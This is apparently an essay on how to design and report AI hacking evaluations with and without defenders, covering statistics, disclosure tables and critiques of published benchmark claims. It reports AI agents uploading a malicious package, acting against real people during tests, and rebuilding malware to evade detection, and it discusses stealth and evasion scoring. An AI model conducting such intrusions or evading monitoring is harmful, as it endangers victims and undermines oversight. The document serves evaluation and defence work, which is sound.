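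The argument holds only if "undefended" means that nobody is monitoring the network. Even a neglected network usually has some patches and access rules, and in *CyberPersistBench* such controls alone eliminated most of the models' successes. A test on a network without them would overstate what an agent could do even to a small business.

The opposing view is that defenders watch the targets people worry about most and will use AI as well. This is why the National Cyber Security Centre cautioned against applying the Zero Energy results to a capable security team. Victims' own staff were first to notice in 52% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, up from 43% in 2024. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 logged events in hours, a task it says would usually take days. When a Claude model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, automatic checks removed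 it after about an hour.

Each of these successes had limits. Within that hour, 15 real systems had run the package. Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models for its analysis, but their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests, so it had to switch to an open-weight model on its own machines. Attackers also use AI to get around defences. Anthropic's September report describes agents that adapted between attempts in real operations for a Russian espionage group, checking whether security products had detected the group's malware and rebuilding it until it was no longer detected.

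Valuable targets also attract more patient attackers. The organizations breached in the espionage campaign included major technology companies and government agencies, and the espionage cases Mandiant investigated typically went unnoticed for far longer than its cases as a whole.

For claims about opportunistic crime against small organisations, the evidence favours the first view, and an uncontested result on a network with ordinary fixed defences is a reasonable estimate. Such a result is not a reasonable estimate for a particular bank or power company, because w is close to 1 and the estimate depends almost entirely on f. But having a security team is not enough reason to assume that f is close to zero. Hugging Face, OpenAI and AISI are all technically skilled and monitor their systems, yet each took days to stop agents that were active on them.

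### Data that would decide between the two views

The most useful missing study would be a set of simulated attacks on a random sample of organisations, with their leaders' permission but without warning their security staff. For each one, the researchers would record when the first alert appeared, when a person first acted on it and when the intruder lost access. The results would include organisations that never noticed and those that responded at once, both of which are missing from the vendors' reports. With a sample of 100, the researchers could estimate the share that notice in time to within about 10 percentage points. Mandiant already advises companies to measure their detection and response times with simulated attacks, but nobody else can learn what is typical from private drills unless the companies share the results.

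Using the same AI agent for every attack, and running it on an undefended range, would also show how much its noisy activity helps defenders detect it. If agents that need four hours to finish on the undefended range usually lose access to defended targets within one hour, the long dwell times of human spies don't indicate how long an agent can go undetected.

At less expense, AI companies could now report, for every campaign they stop, how many organisations the attackers tried, how many they breached and how many victims already knew of the breach when the company contacted them. These companies can see failed attacks made with their models as well as successful ones, whereas incident-response firms mostly can't see the failures. If 80 of the next 100 victims already knew, it would be hard to maintain that most targets are effectively undefended. If only 10 did, uncontested results would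 deserve more weight than critics usually give them. The figures would still omit attackers who run their own models and those the AI companies don't catch.

Either kind of study would need repeating, probably every year, because attackers and defenders are both getting faster.

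## Adding an opponent, or the best substitute for one

Many evaluators could put a defender inside a test network, though few could arrange simulated attacks on a hundred real companies. RAND argued for adding defenders in June 2026, after Claude Code had solved all of its hacking challenges for less than $20 in total. Passing a test that cheap and easy shows little. RAND adds that AI may also be helping defenders, which offence-only tests don't measure. It admits that tests with active defenders are "significantly more complex and expensive" to build, and that their results depend on how skilled the defenders are.

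### Choose the opposition the claim requires

The choice of opponent should follow from the claim, because more opposition doesn't always make a better test.

| Claim | Opposition the test needs |
| --- | --- |
| The agent cannot take over a small company's network | None |
| The agent can write working exploits for a current browser | The browser's full built-in protections |
| The agent can break into small firms that nobody monitors | The patches, access rules and security software such firms usually have |
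| The agent can take over a company with a security team | A live defender who covers the whole network |
| A chatbot's filter is secure | An attacker who can study the filter and try again |

Adding a defender would weaken a test meant to show that an agent lacks a skill, because if the agent failed, nobody could tell whether it lacked the skill or the defender had stopped it. Using an attacker who learns between attempts is practical when the system under test is a filter that answers in seconds, but much less so when each attempt takes two days.

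At every level, the evaluator should disconnect the test network from the internet, because agents that AISI tested with open access took action against real people and organisations.

### Run the same attack with and without the opponent

A matched comparison needs at least two arms (sets of runs under the same conditions), one without the defender and one with it. The model version, prompt, tools, budget, time limit and definition of success should be identical in both. Runs should ideally alternate between the arms, so that an unnoticed change to the model or the network affects both.

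In their June study, Balassone and colleagues put a defender in all 20 runs to see how detectable the attacks were. This suited their main question, whether AI agents can pass for known hacking groups, but they had no undefended runs to compare against, so they could not measure the response loss.

Comparing scores on different tasks doesn't isolate the effect of an opponent. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) report that leading models scored about 70% on tests of security knowledge but only 20–40% in contests where they had to attack and defend at once. Opponents may explain part of that gap, but answering questions is also easier than breaking into a computer.

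If the defender gets time to prepare, a third arm is worth the expense. In this arm, the defender secures the network and then leaves, which separates the effect of preparation from the effect of live response.

Even well-matched arms can differ in ways that have nothing to do with the defender's skill. In sessions longer than eight hours, the attacker that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used began to run out of memory for its own history. Its software summarised the older parts and lost passwords the attacker had already found, so the attacker repeated work. Saving its findings to files reduced the problem but did not remove it. A defender that only delays such an attacker will look better than it should.

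The evaluator should also tune the attacker separately for each arm, within the same limits on effort, because software that works well on an empty network may work poorly on a defended one. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues found that the match between a model and its agent software could change results in attack-and-defence contests by a factor of up to 2.6.

### Fix the opponent's knowledge, head start and powers

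A defender should know roughly as much as a real company's staff would, as the defenders in the April tests on commercial ranges did. An evaluator could bring the network up to an ordinary standard in both arms and start the defender and the attacker together, instead of also giving the defender a head start.

Testers should list in writing what the defender can do, including whether it can change passwords, block addresses or disconnect a machine, and which of these actions need somebody's approval. The list should also cover what the attacker is allowed to do. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues barred the attacker only from the defender's own machine. Also barring it from the monitoring software would have removed one of its best routes, and real intruders follow no such rule.

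**The defender must also keep the network's services running**, because otherwise it can win by switching them off. Hack The Box enforced this in its attack-and-defence matches by checking each team's services throughout and awarding points for availability. For a company network, a script could imitate customers and employees by loading the website, logging in and sending email every minute. The evaluator might require 95% of these checks to succeed. If the defender's own actions lowered the success rate below that, the run would count as a failed defence even if the attacker gained nothing. The logs must record which side caused each outage, since attackers also disrupt services.

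### Measure the opponent's own strength

An agent that succeeds in 20% of attempts against a defender may be weak, or it may be strong and have faced an excellent defender. To tell which, the evaluator also needs to test the defender.

One way to check whether the defender has improved is to keep an older attacking agent unchanged and run it against the defender in every new round of tests. If the older agent's success rate falls from 50% to 20%, the defender has probably improved, which would partly explain a new model's low score.

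Another way is to test the defender's judgement separately. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) introduces ALERT-BENCH, which gives an AI system an alert and lets it search the surrounding records before deciding whether to dismiss or escalate it. Some alerts come from attacks and others from harmless activity. The harmless ones are essential because a defender that escalates everything will catch every attack but be useless in practice.

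Using two defenders of unequal strength shows how much the result depends on the choice of defender. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did this with Opus 4.6 and the smaller alias2-mini, but they gave both models instructions written for Opus. They acknowledge that this put the smaller model at a disadvantage. A defender needs as much tuning as an attacker, because a badly prepared defender makes the response loss look too small, just as weak attacks made the image-classifier defences look stronger than they were.

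### Record times as well as outcomes

For each run, the evaluator should record when the first alert appeared, when the defender first acted on it, and when the attacker lost its last access. The evaluator should also timestamp the attacker's progress.

The time of the first alert is not enough to judge a defender. On the company range in April, the alias2-mini defender noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes and Opus 4.6 after about two hours, but Opus limited the damage more. If a defender never notices the attack, the evaluator should record the detection time as longer than the run, because dropping the run would make the defender look faster than it was.

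Evaluators learn more if they ask the defender for regular judgements during the test. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) proposes dividing a test into stages, for example of 30 minutes each. At the end of each one, an AI defender has to say whether the suspicious activity is isolated or part of a wider attack, and cite the log entries that support its answer. A lucky guess then earns less credit, and the evaluator can see when the defender understood what was happening.

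Times can also show an effect that doesn't appear in the success rates. Suppose an agent takes over the network in all ten runs of each arm, but every defended run takes longer than every undefended one. The success rates are the same, but the times would separate this completely by chance in only about one in 92,000 experiments. For a company whose response team is on its way, that delay may matter more than the success rate.

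### How many runs to make

Fisher's exact test is the usual way to compare success rates in two small arms. It gives the p-value, which is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if the defender made no difference. By convention, a difference counts as detectable if p is below 0.05.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 10 of 10 undefended runs and 5 of 10 defended ones. Five failures can fall among 20 runs in 15,504 ways, and in 252 of these all five are in the defended arm. In another 252, all five are in the undefended arm. A two-sided test counts both groups, because a defender could also raise the agent's success rate. The p-value is therefore 504 divided by 15,504, or about 0.03.

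| Successes without a defender | Successes with a defender | Two-sided p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.03 |
| 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.09 |
| 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.01 |
| 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.06 |
| 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.21 |

With ten runs per arm, a fall from 10 successes to 5 is detectable and a fall to 6 is not. The last row has the same undefended result as the first Mythos test on The Last Ones. Even if a defender had stopped the model in all ten further runs, the comparison would not have shown that the defender made a difference. The newer version's 6 successes would have been enough only if the defender had stopped it every time.

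A test can miss a real difference, and even when it detects one, the estimate may be very imprecise. In the first row, the 95% confidence interval for the response loss runs from about 12 to 76 percentage points, which is enough to show that the defender had an effect but not whether the effect was small or large.

Evaluators should therefore choose the number of runs based on how likely the test is to detect an effect of the size they expect. If a defender cuts the true success rate from 100% to 50%, a test with ten runs per arm will detect the drop 62% of the time, and one with 15 runs per arm will detect it 94% of the time. If the defender cuts the true rate from 30% to zero, ten runs per arm will detect the drop only 15% of the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it requires 21. An 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 30% requires nearly 50 runs per arm.

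The easiest way to reduce these numbers is to choose a network that the agent nearly always takes over when nobody defends it, because a defender can then lower the success rate further. The result may not apply to harder networks, but if it is clear, it is usually more useful than an unclear result from one of them.

These calculations treat each run as independent. Thirty flags captured in one run are not thirty independent trials, because one stolen password may give access to ten of them. In their Hack The Box study, Balassone and colleagues treated 46 team results as independent in Fisher's test and called this conservative. That is doubtful, because the two teams in each match defended identical machines. In 16 of the 23 matches, either both teams patched a flaw or neither did, compared with about 12 expected by chance. The 46 results therefore contain less information than 46 results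 from different machines would.

### People, AI agents or automatic tools

The number of runs largely determines which kind of opponent an evaluator can afford.

| Opponent | Realism | Cost | Repeatability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | Highest, if their skill and working hours resemble the target's | High, because somebody must be on duty throughout | Poor, because they learn from earlier runs and get tired |
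| AI agents | Mixed: they can secure 30 machines within minutes but sometimes lock themselves out | $1.31 to $63 per one-hour session in the April tests | Fair: each run starts afresh, but no two go the same way |
| Automatic tools | Low, because they follow set rules and nobody investigates their alerts | Low once installed | Best |

Suppose an evaluator wants 21 defended runs of an attack that takes 42.6 hours, the median for Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy. A defender would have to be on watch for about 895 hours. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) puts the cost of a professional penetration tester, who breaks into systems with the owner's permission, at $60 an hour. If human defenders cost the same, keeping one on duty would cost about $54,000. In April, a single AI defender in charge of a whole network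 cost between $1.31 and $6.41 per one-hour session. At those rates, the same watch would cost roughly $1,200 to $5,700.

People who know an attack is coming also pay closer attention than usual. An organisation can reduce this problem by not telling its staff the date, but it can't do that 21 times.

A less obvious drawback of AI defenders is that their maker may withdraw or change the model, and then nobody can repeat the test exactly. Platforms can disappear too. Hack The Box has closed the service on which Balassone and colleagues held their matches, so other researchers can't reproduce them there.

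Some tests with no live defender already include automatic tools. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* has monitoring tools that react to what the attacker does, and simulated employees who may or may not fall for a trick. The employees fill a gap in the April tests, which had nobody to open the attacker's phishing emails. Irregular concedes that no simulation can fully reproduce how defenders and other people behave in a working organisation.

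For most evaluators, the best arrangement is probably to install the same automatic tools in both arms, use AI defenders for most of the contested runs, and add a few runs with human defenders. Three or four runs with human defenders are too few to measure a success rate, but they can show whether the AI defenders notice attacks ten times faster than people do. If so, the runs with AI defenders would understate what the attacker could do to a company with a human team.

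### Substitutes, from best to worst

An evaluator with no time to add a defender can still learn something about how the attack would fare against one. The main substitutes, starting with those that can most closely estimate the contested success rate, are log replay, live networks whose defenders hold back, penalties for alerts, separate evasion tasks and alert counts.

In a **log replay**, the evaluator saves all the network logs from an undefended run, mixes them with logs of ordinary office activity, and runs them through the detection software a real company would use. An analyst or AI agent who doesn't know which alerts are real then decides which ones to escalate. Suppose 6 of 10 undefended runs succeeded, and a typical team needs four hours after an escalated alert to shut an intruder out. If only two of the six successful attacks would have finished by then, the estimated contested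 rate is 20%.

An evaluator can run detection software on the logs of a finished run, if they were kept, and repeat the analysis with different software and response times. But the logs are good evidence only up to the point when a defender would have acted. After that, a real attacker would have faced a changed network and might have found another way in. The agent also had no reason to hide during the original run. Telling the agent before a run that detection will count against it partly fixes this.

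Lin and colleagues tested AI agents and ten human professionals on a university's live computer-science networks, which had about 8,000 machines and whose defenders held back. Their own agent system, ARTEMIS, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten people. It submitted 11 findings, nine of which were real flaws. This version cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional. A cheaper version, at $18 an hour, outscored half of the people.

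The network had real users, patches and firewalls, and some of its machines had intrusion detection. But the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the test therefore lacked authentic defensive conditions, and that their samples were too small for reliable statistical comparisons. The study is good evidence that ARTEMIS can find flaws in a large working network, but weak evidence that it could do so against staff who were trying to stop it. If the agents set off more alerts than the human testers did, normal blocking could have changed the ranking.

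A test on a live network would be much more informative if the staff logged every action they let through but would normally have blocked. The evaluator could then report the total number of flaws the agent found and the number it found before the first of those actions. The second number would probably underestimate what the agent could find against staff who respond, because an attacker who loses one route can often try another. Together, the two numbers would give a rough range. Live networks rank below log replay mainly because an evaluator can't reset a university's network and run the attack twenty times, or let an agent do real damage to see how far it would get.

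The evaluator can penalize the agent for triggering alerts, either by deducting points for each one or by ending the run at the first serious one. This gives the agent a reason to avoid detection, which log replay alone does not. But a real team ignores many alerts, so ending the run at the first serious one may be too harsh. It may also be too lenient, because the agent only has to avoid triggering the rules the evaluator thought of.

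*StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) uses a version of this scoring on 14 small hacking tasks. A run counts as a safe success only if the agent solves the task and at least two of three AI judges find that it didn't give itself away. Across eight models, agents solved the task in 68% of runs, but only 44% of runs were safe successes. Kimi K3 solved the task in 92% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 81%, but their safe success rates were almost the same, at 52.5% and 53.8%.

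The combined score is a good idea, but it doesn't show what a defender would have noticed. The judges read a record of the agent's actions and used no detection software. Some faults they looked for, such as altering a real user's account, are careless but might not set off an alarm. All three judges were also among the eight models tested, and human experts have not yet checked their verdicts. The instructions didn't mention stealth, so the scores show how careful agents are by default rather than how careful they can be.

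**Separate evasion tasks.** Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, argue for testing the stages of an attack separately. They studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and looked for the stages that require the most time or skill, since AI could make the most difference by making those stages quicker or easier. They found that existing evaluations had neglected evasion.

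Irregular's tests of GPT-5.2-Codex in December 2025 show why evasion needs its own score. OpenAI reports that the model averaged 79% on simulated network attacks and 80% on finding and exploiting flaws, but 49% on evading detection and defensive controls. Astra scored 52% on evasion nine months later, which is barely an improvement if the tasks stayed comparable.

An evasion score and an attack score can't be combined into a contested success rate, for example by multiplying 79% by 49% to get 39%, because an agent that can evade detection in a short task may fail to do so in the twentieth hour of a long one. GPT-5.2-Codex solved none of the long scenarios in CyScenarioBench, despite its fairly good scores on the separate skills. Separate tasks are most useful as a warning that a model may have a large response loss if it scores much lower on evasion than on attacks.

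**Alert counts.** Counting the alerts an agent sets off takes almost no effort, and a very high count does show that the agent was noisy, but it is a poor guide to whether anyone would have stopped the agent. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* warns that alerts may arrive late, be false or never appear. An alert can end an attack only if somebody reads it, and one may be enough. In the April tests, the monitoring system on the company range recorded 6,192 alerts about password guessing, yet the Opus defender never shut the attacker out. The same model did shut the attacker out on the military range, where 4,157 alerts were recorded.

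## Writing the disclosure

Readers need to know what opposition, if any, the system faced, because a success rate alone doesn't show whether anyone was trying to stop it. AISI's April report on Claude Mythos Preview stated this plainly. Other evaluators leave it out or use a vague word like "defended".

### A filled-in example

Suppose an evaluator tests Kestrel, a fictional hacking agent, on a simulated company network of 25 machines. Kestrel takes over the network in 12 of 20 runs. The evaluator could publish this table with the result.

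| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Level of opposition | Fixed defences and automatic reactions. No person or AI agent responded to the attack. |
| Defences present | Current patches, access rules, and endpoint protection on every machine |
| Defences absent or switched off | No limit on login attempts. We switched off automatic isolation of infected machines because it kept ending runs early. |
| Alerts | Recorded, with a median of 340 per run. Nobody read them, and they did not affect the score. |
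| Starting access | One employee's password, without administrator rights |
| Opponent's knowledge and head start | Not applicable |
| Runs | 20, with none left out. 12 succeeded (60%; 95% confidence interval 36% to 81%), in a median of 9 hours. |
| Budget | 50 million tokens per run. The success rate was still rising at the limit. |
| Model safeguards | The developer turned off refusals of hacking requests. |
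| Interests | The developer paid for the test. |
| Claim supported | With an employee's password, Kestrel can take over this network when nobody responds. |
| Claim not supported | Kestrel can take over a network whose staff act on alerts. |
| Expected direction of bias | For unwatched networks with the same defences, probably too low, because a bigger budget would help. For watched networks, probably too high, by an amount we did not measure. |

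The entry on missing and disabled defences matters because readers will assume ordinary protections were on unless the evaluator says otherwise. The reason for disabling a defence can be as informative as the fact that it was disabled. If automatic isolation was turned off because it kept ending Kestrel's runs early, a company that leaves it on may already be fairly well protected.

Safeguards on the model need a separate entry from defences on the target, because a model that refuses to attack scores zero even if it could have succeeded. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, warn that publishing only results with safeguards on can make a model look less dangerous than it will be once somebody bypasses them. In its *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), which ranks models by hacking ability, the US defence contractor Booz Allen puts an asterisk next to models that refused.

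If a later round adds an AI defender, the evaluator can fill in the opponent's entry with a description such as "The defender had a map of the network and administrator passwords, started at the same moment as the attacker, and could change passwords but not take servers offline." Readers need these details to judge whether a low success rate reflects a weak attacker or a set-up that favoured the defender.

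The reported number of runs should include those with unfavourable results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks evaluators how they address the "file-drawer" risk that such results stay unpublished. An evaluator who tries six arrangements of defenders and reports only the best one publishes an accurate number that will mislead most readers.

The direction of bias is the field evaluators are most likely to leave vague. Readers can't tell from a sentence such as "results may not reflect real-world performance" whether to adjust the number up or down. The direction also depends on the claim, which is why Kestrel's entry gives two.

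A list of limitations is more useful if it says which way each one could bias the results. In the hacking tests in *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model from Meta, the evaluators gave models only basic tools and had not trained the model to attack. Both choices could make the model look weaker than it would be in an attacker's hands. The report concludes that the model poses only a "moderate" cyber risk, so it would help to say beside that conclusion that the tests may understate the model's hacking ability.

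Some details of a test could help attackers. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from a Canadian government department, recommends giving less detail to the public than to trusted bodies or the system's developer. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that an independent body see the withheld details and publish a statement about them. For a hacking test, an evaluator might withhold the detection rules and the exact route the agent took. But secrecy is no reason to omit that nobody defended the simulated network, because attackers can't use that fact.

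### Putting the condition in the headline

Few readers will get as far as the table. A careless headline for the Kestrel result would be:

"Kestrel takes over company networks in 60% of attempts."

A better one would be:

"With nobody defending it, a simulated company network fell to Kestrel in 12 of 20 attempts."

The second sentence is only slightly longer, but it reports what happened on one network instead of making a general statement about companies, and it replaces a percentage with a count that shows how small the test was. **The condition should be in the same sentence as the number**, because anyone who quotes the number will then probably quote the condition too. They are much more likely to leave out a caveat in the next paragraph.

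The headline leaves out the starting password, which the evaluator should put in the next sentence. A headline has room for about one condition, and it should be the one most likely to change what a reader does. For Kestrel that is the missing defender, but for an agent that needed an administrator's password to make any progress, it would be the password.

### What existing standards require

No major reporting standard appears to require evaluators to say whether the test had an opponent, but several have general rules that would lead a careful evaluator to mention it.

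STREAM, a standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria for reporting a test of a dangerous capability, including the number of runs, the safeguards active during testing and any results from alternative conditions. It covers chemical and biological tests. No cyber version seems to exist, although McCaslin and colleagues expect that extending STREAM would be relatively straightforward.

The closest criterion covers the threat a test is about. For full marks, a report must mention any major limitations, such as differences between the measured capability and the real-world one. A report on a hacking test could leave out that the test had no defenders, still meet the minimum, and lose half a point. A cyber version should therefore explicitly cover whether anyone who wanted the system to fail could see what it was doing and act on it.

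STREAM already has a good rule that developers must state which scores would show that a model has a capability and which would show that it lacks it. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, a score below 60% on an easy test is strong evidence against a capability, while a higher score is only minor evidence for it. Developers should treat uncontested hacking tests the same way, because failure without an opponent is stronger evidence that a model would fail against defended targets than success is that it would succeed.

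In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published AI 800-2, a draft on automated tests of language models, and announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. One of the draft's practices is to report qualified claims, which includes not generalising a result beyond its intended scope, according to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026). Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's warning that a statistical analysis may not account for "task environmental conditions".

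An absent defender is one of those conditions, but evaluators would have to work that out themselves, because the Princeton researchers don't say so in their proposals. They propose varying the wording of prompts, the format of data and the reliability of connections. These checks are useful, but a defender would deliberately look for the agent's weak point, unlike a connection that drops by accident.

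The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to go further. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate external validity, meaning that results carry over from the test to real-world conditions. A hacking test without defenders can't demonstrate this for a bank with a security team. A developer could still comply by claiming validity only for unwatched networks, which would be a good outcome if the developer stated that limit plainly.

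The international network, which has ten members including the UK, the US and the EU, tells evaluators to acknowledge what a test leaves out and to match the conditions of real use as far as practical. But its guidance excludes tests of AI agents and the interpretation of results, although the network notes that many of the practices apply to agents too. A missing defender is mostly a problem of interpreting agent tests, so it falls outside the guidance's scope. In *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network does say that evaluators who make claims about real-world effects should explain their justifications and uncertainties.

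The clearest statement comes from *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, published in February 2026 by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. It observes that cyber ranges may fail to capture real-world contexts because they test agents "in an environment without defenders". This observation is about the method and does not set a rule for reporting.

Its members would benefit from such a rule, because some of their danger thresholds refer to opponents. Anthropic's threshold mentions "hard-to-detect network intrusions", and one of Meta's covers exploiting unknown flaws before defenders can find and patch them. To tell whether a test bears on Anthropic's threshold, a reader needs to know whether anything in the test was trying to detect the model.

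### The Cyber Weapon Index

Booz Allen announced the first results of its index in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), which opens with the claim that "autonomous offensive cyber has arrived". The index averages two scores, one for finding software flaws and one for how far a model gets in taking over a company-style network. Claude Mythos did best of the 18 models in the first round. Given a stolen employee password, it gained administrator control of the network in every attempt, and it also broke in from outside without a password.

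Booz Allen calls the network "live, defended". The network had intrusion-detection sensors, which the company used to verify what the models had done. But Booz Allen doesn't say whether any person or program acted on the sensors' alerts, or whether there was a penalty for setting them off. It also doesn't list the network's other protections, so "defended" could mean anything from a few access rules to a full security team.

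Sanabria (2026), a specialist, found in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that the method was unclear about whether the network had security controls or active defenders, and assumed it had neither. That is nearly the opposite of Booz Allen's description. The October update of the index, in which Claude Opus 5 took the lead, doesn't settle the question because it refers only to a "controlled network environment".

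Booz Allen also leaves out the number of attempts, saying only that it repeated each test. Success on "every attempt" would give a 95% confidence interval for the success rate of 29% to 100% with three attempts, and 88% to 100% with 30.

Other parts of the disclosure are good. Booz Allen reports whether a model started with a password, and it scores models using the network's logs instead of the model's output. It also discloses that each model worked without supporting software, and that a Claude Sonnet model rivalled Mythos once it had such software, which is a large elicitation shortfall. The index may therefore be too low for a well-equipped attacker if the network is unwatched, and too high for almost any attacker if it is watched.

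The most surprising omission is that Booz Allen doesn't name the attacking models, describe the network or give the number of runs for a second set of tests. Later in the document, it reports that coordinated defences in these tests, using deception and other active measures, cut AI attackers' success by more than 95%. If that figure applied to Mythos with a stolen password, Mythos's success rate would fall from 100% to below 5%. This would be among the most useful results in the document, but readers can't tell whether the figure applies.

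Booz Allen may still be right that autonomous hacking has arrived, because it also cites real attacks, including the espionage campaign that used Claude and the break-in at Hugging Face. Those incidents support the announcement better than the index does. The index would be stronger evidence if Booz Allen added a sentence on who, if anyone, responded to the sensors.

### "From 100% to 0%"

A disclosure can mislead just as easily in the defender's favour. In April 2026, Alias Robotics announced in a press release, *Operating cyber defense at AI speed*, that attackers' success had fallen "from 100% to 0% under active AI defense" in tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues.

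The claim has a basis, probably the results on the smallest network. But the press release omits which models attacked or defended, how many runs there were, and where the defenders were placed. It also omits the arrangements that failed and the outage that the defenders caused on the larger network.

The press release also says that specialised models running on the customer's own machines achieved "comparable results". That was true on three of the four networks. On the fourth, a simulated company network, alias2-mini made no difference. A customer choosing a product to protect a company would want to know this.

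A fair version would be hardly any longer: "In single one-hour runs on a small test network, an AI attacker captured all six flags with no defender, four with a defender on one machine, and none with defenders on every machine." This is still good publicity for AI defence, and customers could also see from it that they would need to protect the whole network, which they can't see from the original.

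### What happens to caveats in the news

Even a clearly stated test condition can be left out when others report the result. Mathur's headline about GPT-6 Astra says that OpenAI's models solved the "hardest cybersecurity simulation", but doesn't mention that the simulation had no security team. The article does quote AISI's warning that a real attacker would have to avoid or outpace any team that was monitoring and responding. But it then adds that these barriers "may not meaningfully stop an attack", and gives no evidence for this. The test couldn't have provided any, since no such team took part.

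Retelling can also make a claim stronger. In July 2026, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that static tests no longer capture how the most advanced models behave in realistic environments. A day later, The Next Web's *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests built to measure them* (2026), citing Axios, reported that the tools for measuring how dangerous AI can be "have stopped working". The second claim goes further, because a test that is too easy to separate the best models can still show that a model has a skill and identify weak models.

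Other journalists include the source's caveats. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's warning against reading a single benchmark result as a precise measure of capability, and its uncertainty about whether a recent jump began a faster trend.

Four articles are too few to show how often reporters keep caveats, but both of the articles that kept AISI's caution quoted it directly. Evaluators could make the main condition easier to quote by stating it near the top of the announcement in one short sentence that makes sense by itself, such as "Nobody was defending the network," rather than in a paragraph on external validity.

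Like journalists, insurers are non-specialists who use these results. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that insurers already use evaluation data to price liability cover for companies that operate AI agents. It argues that NIST's advice on qualified claims is written for technical readers and should also address readers who may not know what a benchmark's usual caveats imply. An underwriter who receives only a score can't tell that the opponent in the test was unable to respond.

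### Do caveats make people complacent?

There are reasonable objections to disclosing these limitations in detail. A hospital manager who reads that "the test had no defenders" may decide that a hospital with a security team has nothing to fear, although nobody tested that. A long list of limitations also makes an unwelcome result easier to dismiss. Many real networks have nobody watching them, and organisations with good security staff have taken days to stop AI agents. If a warning is roughly right, burying it in qualifications could do more harm than a slightly exaggerated headline.

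A disclosure can reassure managers too much, mostly when its caveats are vague or give only reasons the score may be too high. If no defenders took part, the evaluator can say that the result against defenders is unknown. The evaluator can also name the organisations the result does apply to, such as small firms that nobody monitors, and mention that a bigger budget would probably have raised the score. These details give a manager less excuse to relax than a bare statement that the test was unrealistic.

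Length is easier to deal with, because the headline can state one condition and a table can list the rest for people who need them. Leaving conditions out to keep readers alarmed is a poor alternative, because security staff will notice and may take the next warning less seriously.

Where possible, the evaluator should replace the caveat with a rough estimate. Kestrel needed nine hours. If a security team takes an average of one day to shut an attacker out, Kestrel's success rate falls from 60% to about 41% under the simple race calculation used earlier. If the team takes an average of four hours, it falls to about 6%. These figures depend on that calculation's assumptions, so the evaluator should label them as illustrations. But unlike the 60% alone or a general warning about realism, they give the hospital manager a reason to find out how quickly the hospital's team responds.

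## Judging a published result: the UK's hardened-network test

AISI's tests on simulated company networks are useful for practising how to read a disclosure. Between April and December 2026, AISI published results on three networks. It stated most of the test conditions plainly and named some conclusions it would not draw. None of the tests included a live defender.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

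The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small company, from the first look around the network to complete control of it. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April, Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across all runs, so its seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

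The average number of steps completed is useful for comparing models that rarely finish. It is a weaker measure of danger, because an attacker who completes 18 steps without finishing may gain nothing and could be noticed at each step.

AISI concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to, a claim that stays close to the test conditions.

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, includes operational technology, the computers that control industrial machinery. Mythos failed to complete it in April. AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test showed little about how well it could attack industrial systems.

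A claim of inability based on that failure would also have been out of date within weeks. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

AISI inferred that later versions of the same model can noticeably change estimates of what it can do. This is plausible, and the Cooling Tower result supports it, but the scores on The Last Ones are weak evidence. Two equally capable versions, given ten runs each, would differ by at least three successes more than a third of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.37).

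AISI also changed how it described these networks. It called The Last Ones "weakly defended" in April and again in December, but in May it described both ranges as "undefended". "Undefended" is more accurate for a network with no defenders or defensive tools.

### Did undefended ranges stop being useful?

In April, AISI predicted that ranges without defences would soon fail to separate the strongest models. By July, this had largely come true on The Last Ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the whole simulation, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI still said then that its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and alert penalties.

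Although the range has become too easy for the leading models, it can still be used to rank weaker ones and track how quickly they catch up. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (anyone can download and run it), did about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.5, which put open models roughly seven months behind the best closed ones on this test.

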